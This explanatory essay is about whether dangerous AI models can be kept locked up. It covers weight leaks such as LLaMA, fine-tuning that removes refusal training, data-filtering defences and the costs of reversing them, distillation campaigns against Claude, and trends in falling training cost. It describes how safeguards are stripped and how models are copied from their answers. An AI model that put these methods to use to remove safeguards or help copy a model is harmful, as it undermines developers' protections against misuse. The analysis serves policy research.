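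Some thieves have less reason than a state to keep stolen weights secret. A criminal group could sell copies, and an employee who leaks weights on principle wants everyone to have them. Even a state may lose its copy, as the NSA lost its hacking tools. Once the file is public, the result is the same as if the company had published it.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta's LLaMA was the first widely known case of this. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced a family of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion weights. Researchers could apply for the files for non-commercial work, but Meta didn't put them online. On 3 March someone posted a torrent link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Everyone who downloads a file by torrent also passes pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the torrent kept working.

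On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, which could run the smallest model on a MacBook. It stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, cutting the file from about 13 gigabytes to about 4. Within days, other people were running the model, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer that costs less than $100.

On 13 March researchers at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version of the same small model that they had spent less than $600 training to follow instructions. They soon took their public demo offline because of its cost and unreliable answers, but the training data and code stayed online. By the end of March another group of university researchers had spent about $300 training the 13-billion-weight model to make a chatbot called Vicuna.

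Some of these researchers may have received the weights legitimately from Meta, so the leak may not account for all of their work. But it did let anyone copy that work at home. Meta had given the file itself to many outsiders, and it leaked after a week. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic avoided this risk by letting partners use a model on its servers without giving them the weights.

The LLaMA leak probably did little lasting harm. The model was much weaker than those that worry people in 2026, and in July 2023 Meta released its successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. The leak made weights of roughly that quality public about four months early.

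### Why safeguards don't survive fine-tuning

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned most of what it knows. This training mostly changes when the model uses its knowledge, which stays in the weights. Someone with the weights can make the model answer again with a little more training, because it only has to stop refusing, not learn the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who called this kind of refusal training a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

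In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. At least one kind made each model comply with harmful requests while it kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. This included five models that researchers had hardened against tampering.

Most people who want a model without safeguards don't have to make one themselves. CBS News searched Hugging Face for the term used for models whose refusals have been removed and found more than 8,000 models. Many are probably variants of the same few originals. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, said that every open-weight model has a version with its refusals removed.

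Safeguards can also disappear by accident. A company might fine-tune a model on its own customer records and weaken the refusals without noticing. Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often miss the change.

### Attempts to make open weights safer

Developers have tried to build safeguards that are harder to remove, but most have failed when others tested them. Casper and colleagues found that developers often claim their methods resist thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning. When outside researchers test these methods, the best hold for only several hundred steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of text.

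A more promising approach is to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. A program searched the training text for suspicious terms. One version of the method removed every document with two or more such terms, about 8 to 9% of the text. In another, a second program checked some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used in training.

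The filtered models knew much less than the unfiltered model about biology topics that researchers use as a safer stand-in for weapons knowledge, but did as well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back.

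The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a relevant scientific summary, it answered questions about the summary roughly as well as an unfiltered model. A model with a search tool could find such summaries itself, but so could a person with a search engine, so the model may not add much in those cases.

O'Brien and colleagues doubted that 10,000 training steps was enough protection, since anyone able to run a hundred could probably run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They thought good training material might be harder to get. The stand-in material and its tests had cost over $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material would probably be harder still to assemble.

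Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone with suitable data could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard with less than $100 of computing. They also tested models trained on proteins rather than text. Leaving virus proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting how those proteins behave, especially the larger models. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost ability, and for the largest model, with 3 billion weights, it took at most about $80 of computing.

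Larger models cost more to restore. Restoring the largest protein model took up to 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 0.4% of its training compute. If the same share applied to a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, restoring it would cost roughly $270,000. That would deter most individuals but not a government or a rich criminal group. No published test has used a model close to that size, so the real cost could be very different.

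Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text from the training data and also repeatedly adjusted the weights during training to make the model worse at predicting such text. In a model with 1 billion weights, restoring the medical knowledge then took over twenty times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone. This is a large improvement, but twenty times $100 is still only $2,000. The extra text required would matter more if such text were scarce.

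Filtering works best against dangers that depend on specialized facts found in a small part of the training data. It is harder to apply to hacking, because attacking a system and repairing it take the same knowledge of software. When Moonshot AI removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, for example, the model's hacking ability fell only modestly on the company's own test.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests a compromise for closed models, in which the public gets a filtered version and trusted users get a complete one. A company could also publish the filtered version's weights, which would give the public a useful open model and leave the company with fewer secrets to protect. But it would still face the difficulty of keeping the complete version locked up.

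### How a released model can become more dangerous

A developer tests a model before releasing it, but the people who download it can keep improving it for years. They can connect it to search engines, laboratory software or programs that let it write and run code. A model trained on filtered data may gain the most from such tools, because it can look up the information that was left out of its training.

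People who hold the weights can also let the model work on a request for longer, even for a week, because they aren't bound by the time limits that a company selling access can set. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, science and software when models used more computing power to work through intermediate steps.

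More training can also make a released model more capable. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on a few examples, combined with longer reasoning, can make a model much more capable than its developer advertised. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training K3 further after its weights were public. Other organizations with enough computing power could have tried the same with their own copies.

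Developers can allow for this by tampering with a model themselves before release and measuring how dangerous it becomes. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight family, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had published the results of deliberate harmful fine-tuning before release. These tests can use only the methods that exist at the time. If later methods might add the equivalent of a year's progress, a careful developer should ask whether a model a year more advanced would be safe to publish.

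An old model can improve only so far, and at some point it becomes cheaper to start from a newer one. A closed model can also improve in ways that surprise its developer, but the developer can then restrict it or take it offline.

### The hardware needed to run a released model

Someone who has the weights still needs computers to run the model. A model with a trillion weights stored at 4 bits each needs 500 gigabytes of memory (10¹² × 4 / 8 bytes), plus some working space. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes, so it would take at least sixteen of them, which cost about $40,000. Eight H100 chips have 640 gigabytes in total, and renting them costs $32 an hour at the $4 per chip per hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume.

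Kimi K3.1 Pro can also run more slowly from a server's ordinary memory, because it uses only 104 billion of its weights for each token, or 52 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. A server that reads 300 gigabytes per second from memory could produce at most about six tokens per second. A 100,000-token answer would take nearly five hours, which might be acceptable to a group that can wait.

Once a model's weights are public, hardware limits how many copies someone can run much more than it limits who can run one. A group that wants advice on making a pathogen may need only one slow copy, but a group that wants to attack thousands of companies at once needs many fast ones, which means buying or renting a lot of chips. Governments that monitor chip sales and cloud companies could still notice those purchases or rentals.

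Smaller models are also catching up. The AI research institute Epoch AI reported in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. Its analysis (copy on the Longterm Wiki) found that one gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models matching the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch thinks the delay in practical use may be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on standard tests.

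Models that run on phones are further behind. In *Gemma 4 vs GPT 4o*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz describes one such model, free from Google, that matched GPT-4o's score on a coding test 23 months later. He uses only that one test, so the result is weak evidence about other abilities.

These are new, smaller models with similar scores. The original trillion-weight file still needs 500 gigabytes, although the chips to run it get cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better models, better chips and competition together cut the price of a given test score five- to tenfold each year. At that rate, a task that cost $10,000 in computing would cost between $100 and $400 two years later. None of these measurements directly covers dangerous abilities, and a small model that does well on exam questions may still fail at a long, complicated attack.

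### Whether old models become harmless

Leaked models matter less as better ones appear. Hardly anyone would choose the original LLaMA in 2026, because much better models are free. But attackers ignore an old model only because a stronger one is available, which doesn't reduce the risk if the stronger one is dangerous. If every newer model stayed locked up, the leaked one would remain the best that attackers could get.

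An old model becomes harmless if defenders fix what it could attack. This is plausible for well-maintained software, where defenders can use a newer model to find and repair the flaws the old one would find. Old power and water systems improve much more slowly, as do defences against new biological viruses, so an old model could stay dangerous in those areas for years.

The damage from a leak also depends on how soon attackers would have had an equal model anyway. Suppose a dangerous model leaks in 2027, and defences against it will be ready in 2030. If an equal model would have become public in 2028, the leak lengthens the dangerous period from two years to three. If all such models would otherwise have stayed locked up until 2030, the leak adds all three years.

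## Copying a locked model by training on its answers

Even if a company guards its weights perfectly, others could copy much of what its model can do by training their own models on its answers. Developers call this distillation. The model that gives the answers is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but the method also works for an outsider who can only put questions to the teacher.

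### What a student learns from a teacher

Suppose a developer wants its model, the student, to get better at repairing software. The developer gives 100,000 broken programs to the locked model, the teacher, discards the repairs that don't work, and trains the student to predict the rest one token at a time. The student learns how the teacher repairs programs, such as by reading the error message first and testing a guess before changing anything. The developer never needs the teacher's weights, and the student's weights may be quite different in number and arrangement.

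The original method, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, trains the student to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 90% and Sydney 8%. If p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x and q(x) is the student's, training minimises −Σ p(x) log q(x). Someone who sees only the text minimises −log q(x) for the one token the teacher chose. Over many answers, the average of the second quantity approaches the first, so a student can learn the same thing from text, but less efficiently.

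Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that paid services don't reveal the information the original distillation method needs. People now use "distillation" to mean training a student model on text that a stronger teacher model wrote. He adds that researchers have often found that a particular teacher's answers made the student worse.

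The student doesn't learn abilities that the teacher never displays. If a company's filters block questions about making viruses more dangerous, the student has no answers on that subject to train on. Filters give less protection against hacking, because a student that learns to write and debug code from permitted answers has learned much of what hacking takes. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) also warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards.

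The amount of text involved is small. Lambert's team trained Olmo 3 on about 20 billion tokens of example answers, or roughly 80 gigabytes. At a limit of 10 kilobytes per second, Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights would take years to get out, but the answers would take about three months. At Claude Fable 5.2's list price, 20 billion tokens of output would cost $800,000.

### What the companies disclosed

In February 2026 OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from OpenAI's models for distillation. Google's security researchers described similar attempts on Gemini, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

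Anthropic published the most detailed figures. It reported that month that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, in a letter to two senators, it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes the letter. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* lists the abilities the campaign targeted.

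| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading answers for reinforcement learning |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, operating a computer |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use over many steps |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering and reasoning over many steps |

Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours, which is hard to explain as ordinary use. But only Anthropic can see its logs, and it competes with these companies and wants tighter limits on the chips they can buy.

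The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of the effect. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have made a negligible difference to its next model. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, which he considers enough to improve the later stages of training meaningfully. On the same assumption, Alibaba collected 290 to 720 billion.

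### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's cyber defence agency) officially accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation. In their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies write that these companies have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' work on AI. They also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the real cost of the distilled data.

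Some details of the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. DeepSeek may have used it for later versions, but can't have used it for the R1 released in January 2025.

The agencies also write that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had made the same claim in July. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. That is good evidence that K3 was trained on text written by some version of Claude.

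It is much weaker evidence about Fable. Because Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for most of June, outsiders had less than three weeks to use it before Moonshot presented K3 on 16 July. Lambert later concluded in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that training on Fable 5's answers probably had no effect on K3. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that other researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and to K3's own technical innovations. The agencies may have unpublished evidence, but Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges with earlier Claude models would explain the wrong name just as well.

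China's Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory the next day as baseless. It called distillation a neutral method that companies everywhere use, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms. The ministry also said that American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models extensively, according to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. Moonshot declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to its report in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

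The ministry has a point about double standards. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026) notes that Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's output to train xAI's models. His admission doesn't answer the charge of using fraudulent accounts, but it means that a company that wants to keep a model locked up has to worry about domestic rivals too.

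### How much of the catching up it explains

Sayash Kapoor, who expects non-proliferation to gain a few months at most, doubts that distillation explains why Chinese models follow American ones so closely. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic blocks customers in China, yet the gap between American and Chinese models has not widened. He thinks American observers give Chinese laboratories too little credit for improving their training methods. He also argues that once one developer shows something is possible, others know where to put their effort.

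The steady gap is weaker evidence than it first seems, because some companies got around the restrictions. By Anthropic's count, four companies it had tried to exclude still had more than 45 million exchanges with Claude, and Moonshot eventually tried to reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning. So the gap shows that incomplete restrictions haven't slowed Chinese companies much, but a complete cut-off might slow them more.

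The way developers now train models gives a better reason to doubt how much copying can achieve. Reinforcement learning can only reward attempts that succeed, so a model that never solves a task has nothing to learn from. A teacher's answers can get it started. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that most of the gains come after that point, from the model's own attempts. DeepSeek had already trained a version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of reasoning to copy, and it worked, though less efficiently. This is imperfect evidence, because the internet text used to train a model may include many AI-written answers.

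Lambert agrees that examples from a teacher model are only the start of a long process, and thinks they help most when a model enters a field where it is weak. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, so losing access to it may be less of a setback than expected. He expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning grows.

Supporters of the opposite view point to computing power. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 in which the United States controlled about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China about 14%. Yet Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average since 2023. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that laboratories with little compute are unlikely to find new methods much faster than those with plenty. If that is right, Chinese companies must be getting some of their progress from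 elsewhere, and American models' answers are an obvious source. A teacher model can also help with reinforcement learning by writing tasks and grading attempts, and Anthropic saw DeepSeek use Claude this way. Lambert replies that there were very few samples and that grading this way with the strongest models would cost too much.

This argument supports some kind of copying, but it doesn't show that Chinese companies copied by training on a model's answers. They could have learned as much from published research. Just Security, which wants sanctions on the companies, concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much any copying campaign improved a model.

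The dispute matters more for the race between the United States and China than for a lock meant to last decades. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that ending distillation for good would be a temporary setback for some laboratories, mostly the independent ones. Even if ending it doubled a seven-month lag, the extra seven months would be a small part of a twenty-year lock. Once an open model has learned an ability, other developers can train their own models on its answers, and no company can cut off their access.

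### Models that outsiders could not question

The best test of whether withholding a model slows rivals would be a model that nobody outside its company could use, and Claude Mythos Preview comes close. Within five months of its restricted release, OpenAI had a comparable model, and Z.AI had an open-weight model that an American developer judged comparable at building working attacks. OpenAI's model suggests that a well-funded rival can catch up without being a customer. Open models usually trail closed ones on public sale by two to six months, so withholding Mythos Preview seems to have added little delay.

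That is one developer's judgement of one skill, and Z.AI had access to similar models. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports the agencies' finding that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026. Anthropic told the senators that distillation would help China reach Mythos Preview's level sooner. Z.AI may therefore have matched a locked model partly by learning from weaker ones on sale. If so, stopping this would require a company to withhold the weaker models too, which would be far more expensive.

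### Selling the model or withholding it

A company that holds a dangerous model can use it in three main ways, and the safer ones cost it more.

| Who may use the model | What outsiders can copy | What the holder gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with filters | Everything the filters allow | Little |
| Vetted organizations | Whatever a dishonest or careless customer passes on | Most sales, and help for defenders who haven't applied |
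| The company's own staff | Almost nothing directly | All sales, and all outside defensive use |

Frontier companies spend billions on training and earn it back by selling subscriptions and access to their models. Lambert thinks a company that saw distillation as an extreme risk could offer its model only inside its own products, but he doesn't expect any leading laboratory to give up selling direct access soon. Competitors could still train on the answers those products give.

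Most companies therefore try to make the answers they sell less useful for training. Anthropic's models summarise their reasoning instead of showing it in full. The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, limiting how deeply the model reasons for them, or secretly switching them to a weaker model.

Companies will sometimes suspect the wrong customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a million customers are copying the model. A detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand honest customers would flag about 1,000 honest customers, or about eleven for every copier it caught. Some of them would be researchers or security teams who would never learn why their answers had got worse. This is close to the silent switching that Anthropic apologized for in June.

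Detection also can't catch all copying, because a provider doesn't control an answer after a genuine customer has received it. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) doubts that anyone can stop the practice entirely. Just Security argues that the government should instead punish the companies that do it, first by restricting their access to American technology and eventually by cutting them off from American finance. Sanctions could hurt a large company with foreign customers, though China might retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. Sanctions would do much less against a small, unidentified group.

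Withholding the model from every customer doesn't fully prevent copying either. Lambert notes that frontier laboratories use internal-only models to write training data for the models they sell. Some of the locked model's ability then reaches the public product, and anyone who trains a model on the product's answers can copy it. To prevent that, a company would have to stop using its best model to develop its products, and that use is one of the main reasons to build such a model.

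## How cheaply others could train an equivalent model

A group that can neither steal a locked model nor train on its answers can still build its own, though in 2026 only rich organizations can do this for a frontier model. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that training one takes 10,000 or even 100,000 AI chips, while running the finished model takes only a few. But the compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. How long the expense of training keeps others from matching a locked model depends on how fast that requirement falls and whether it ever stops falling.

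### Two effects of cheaper training

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance each year, so organizations that could already train strong models can train stronger ones.

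Both effects come from better chips, which do more operations per dollar, and better algorithms, which get more performance out of each operation. An investment of i dollars buys f_h(i) operations, which the algorithms turn into performance p = f_a(f_h(i)), and the two kinds of gain multiply.

In image recognition, for example, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed accuracy every nine months, while AI chips doubled their operations per dollar about every two years. Together, these trends imply a fall in training cost of about 160-fold in four years. Pilz and colleagues report that training a program to classify 93% of images correctly on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 200-fold.

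To show how this affects different actors, they imagine a large company, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. At first none of them can train a model with a certain ability. As training gets cheaper, the large company becomes able to, then the mid-sized company, and finally the individual. By then the large company has a much stronger model.

Meanwhile, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a small group with a fixed compute budget would wait about a year and a half longer to match each year's frontier model than it waited to match the previous year's (ln 5 / ln 3 ≈ 1.5). The group would fall further behind the leaders every year but would still eventually reach every ability that only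 the leaders once had.

A more capable model gives less of an advantage where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a better one adds almost nothing. Some dangerous abilities may have a ceiling too. Once a model can give a correct recipe for a pathogen, a more capable model can't make the recipe much more correct. Pilz and colleagues also doubt that the owner of a stronger biology model could easily find a cure for a pathogen designed with a weaker one.

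### Estimates of how fast the requirement falls

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute it takes each year to reach the same performance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

The compute needed to train an equivalent language model is usually estimated to fall threefold a year. This figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That estimate covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict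 text, not the later reinforcement learning.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls about sixfold a year. To get a measure that works for newer models too, they used results from 38 tests to put 179 models on a single scale of ability. They then compared models that one developer had trained in the same way with different amounts of compute, and found that multiplying the compute by 2.7 added about 0.168 points. The best models were gaining about 0.297 points a year beyond what their extra compute explained, which Ho and colleagues credited to better methods. Getting that gain from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much compute.

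The 0.168 figure is the weak point because it comes from only twelve models in three of Meta's Llama families. Llama 2 implies a fourfold fall a year, and Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold fall. The full range runs from almost no progress to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method, measuring how much the least training compute used to reach a given test score fell between 2023 and 2025. Across many scores, the median fall was 16-fold a year and the weighted average about 60-fold. Results for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, because one model trained with unusually little or unusually much compute can set the trend for that score.

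A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that Grok 3 and one Llama model had used far more compute than they needed, which made the next model to match them look like a breakthrough. Removing both gave an average yearly reduction in compute of 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. The commenter withdrew the objection but still thought the method too sensitive to small choices. Even so, he predicted that the least compute needed to reach one high score would fall to about a thirteenth after a year. MIRI's overall guess is a 20-fold reduction per year, with a range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

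More recent estimates are lower. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this literature, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", and gives a guess of tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted. Tadepalli, at the research centre GovAI, combined four earlier estimates in October 2026 and got 2.5-fold. He is studying AI that does research, so half the weight in his average goes to the compute needed to run a model at a given score, which makes his figure an imperfect guide to training costs.

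| Estimate | What it measures | Fall per year | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | Not given |
| Ho's 2024 estimate | Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold | 1.8 to 6.4 |
| Ho and colleagues | Best language models on a combined scale | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each test score, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |
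| Epoch AI | Judgement from published studies | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Tadepalli | Average of four estimates, half of it inference | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 |

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement is about whether to count the cost of running a model as well as the cost of training it. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model scored higher and took about a tenth of the compute to train, but it costs more to run because it writes much longer answers. MIRI counts the whole reduction as progress in training, although some of the cost has moved from training to running the model. That may be the right choice for judging danger, since an attacker who needs one good answer can wait for a long one.

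Estimates also differ on whether to include models that learned from stronger ones. Ho and colleagues exclude these models from their main estimate where they can identify them. MIRI includes them because real newcomers would use any model they could get. The effect can be large. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability and took only 3% of the compute to train.

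Better data may explain much of the rest. A tenfold gain in efficiency each year would add up to about a million-fold over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI doubts that algorithms alone could account for this, since the two designs are not that different. Over the same period, developers replaced raw web pages with heavily cleaned and often machine-written text. Newcomers would have to make or buy similar data.

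Some methods also help more in larger training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Tadepalli reports Gundlach's estimate that new methods made frontier-sized runs 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, with only a factor of 2.6 coming from improvements that help equally at every size. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the frontier estimate extrapolates to runs about 100,000 times larger.

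If the pattern holds, the cost of training a model to a given level of ability will fall quickly at first and then more slowly, because each improvement shrinks the training run needed and improvements help less on smaller runs. A rate measured on the largest runs would therefore overstate how soon someone could train such a model in a basement.

The fastest estimates also describe models that outsiders could already use. MIRI thinks catching up may be faster than pushing the frontier, because newcomers can train on the leading model's answers and know that the goal is reachable. If a company keeps a dangerous model entirely to itself, outsiders may still learn that it exists, but they can't train on its answers. If somebody publishes an equal model, most people have no reason to train one. For an ability that really is locked up, threefold to tenfold a year is a better guess than sixtyfold.

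### How long until a newcomer can afford it

Let C be the cost of the first model, B the newcomer's budget, and f the factor by which the cost falls each year. After T years the cost is C/f^T. The newcomer can afford it when C/f^T = B, which means f^T = C/B. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

T = ln(C/B) / ln(f)

If the first model cost $1 billion to train and the newcomer has $1 million, the cost must fall by a factor of 1,000 (C/B) before the newcomer can train an equivalent model. If the cost falls threefold each year (f = 3), the newcomer waits ln(1,000)/ln(3), or about 6.3 years.

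Cheaper chips shorten the wait until a newcomer can afford to train an equivalent model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in operations per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts it at about 1.5-fold, averaged over six decades. Gains from methods and chips multiply, so a threefold gain from methods and a 1.3-fold gain from chips make f = 3.9. The table uses the lower figure for chips.

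| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until $1 million is enough, methods only | Years until $1 million is enough, with cheaper chips | Years until $10,000 is enough, with cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 7.5 | 5.9 | 9.8 |
| 3-fold | 6.3 | 5.1 | 8.5 |
| 6-fold | 3.9 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| 10-fold | 3.0 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| 16-fold | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

An error in the starting cost matters less than an error in the rate. If the first model cost $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the newcomer waits 2.1 years longer at f = 3, but only about seven months longer at f = 60. In every row of the table, the wait is under ten years, even for someone with $10,000. So unless progress slows a great deal, high training costs would not keep others from training an equivalent model for as long as a lock meant to last decades.

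The formula also applies to chip counts. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train and training efficiency triples each year, eight chips of the same kind could train an equivalent model in the same time after 8.6 years. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, eight chips would be enough after 5.3 years. Toner imagines a cluster of this size in a basement. Barnett thinks controls on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

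A newcomer may be much less skilled than the first developer. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. With a 61-fold gap, the less efficient developer would wait 3.7 years longer than the more efficient one if f is 3, or 2.3 years if f is 6.

Data and staff may not get cheaper as fast as compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that data and staff accounted for $50 million of the original $1 billion, and that their cost falls 1.5-fold a year while the cost of compute falls threefold. After 6.3 years, compute costs about $1 million, but data and staff still cost almost $4 million. The total takes almost ten years to fall to $1 million.

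Newcomers can train a published model further instead of starting from random weights. If an open model already had most of the dangerous ability, and the remaining training cost a tenth of the original run, the wait would be 2.1 years shorter at f = 3. Locking up weights therefore protects less if developers keep publishing models that fall just short of the dangerous level.

### What the short lag of open models leaves out

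As described earlier, most open models trail closed ones by two to six months on general tests. According to one developer, Z.AI's open model took about five months to rival Claude Mythos Preview at building attacks. People sometimes infer from these figures that everyone will soon have whatever the leading developers have.

But they compare rich organizations with each other. At the rental prices used earlier, 10¹⁸ FLOP costs about $3.50, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's main training run would have cost about $67 million, excluding other development costs. Moonshot also needed engineers who could keep thousands of chips working together, which Pilz and colleagues describe as a difficult skill in itself.

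A short lag between the leader and a well-funded rival doesn't mean that groups with much less money will catch up as quickly. Under the formula, if methods improve sixfold a year, a company with half the leader's budget needs less than five months to catch up (ln 2 / ln 6 = 0.39 years), while a group with a thousandth of the budget needs 3.9 years.

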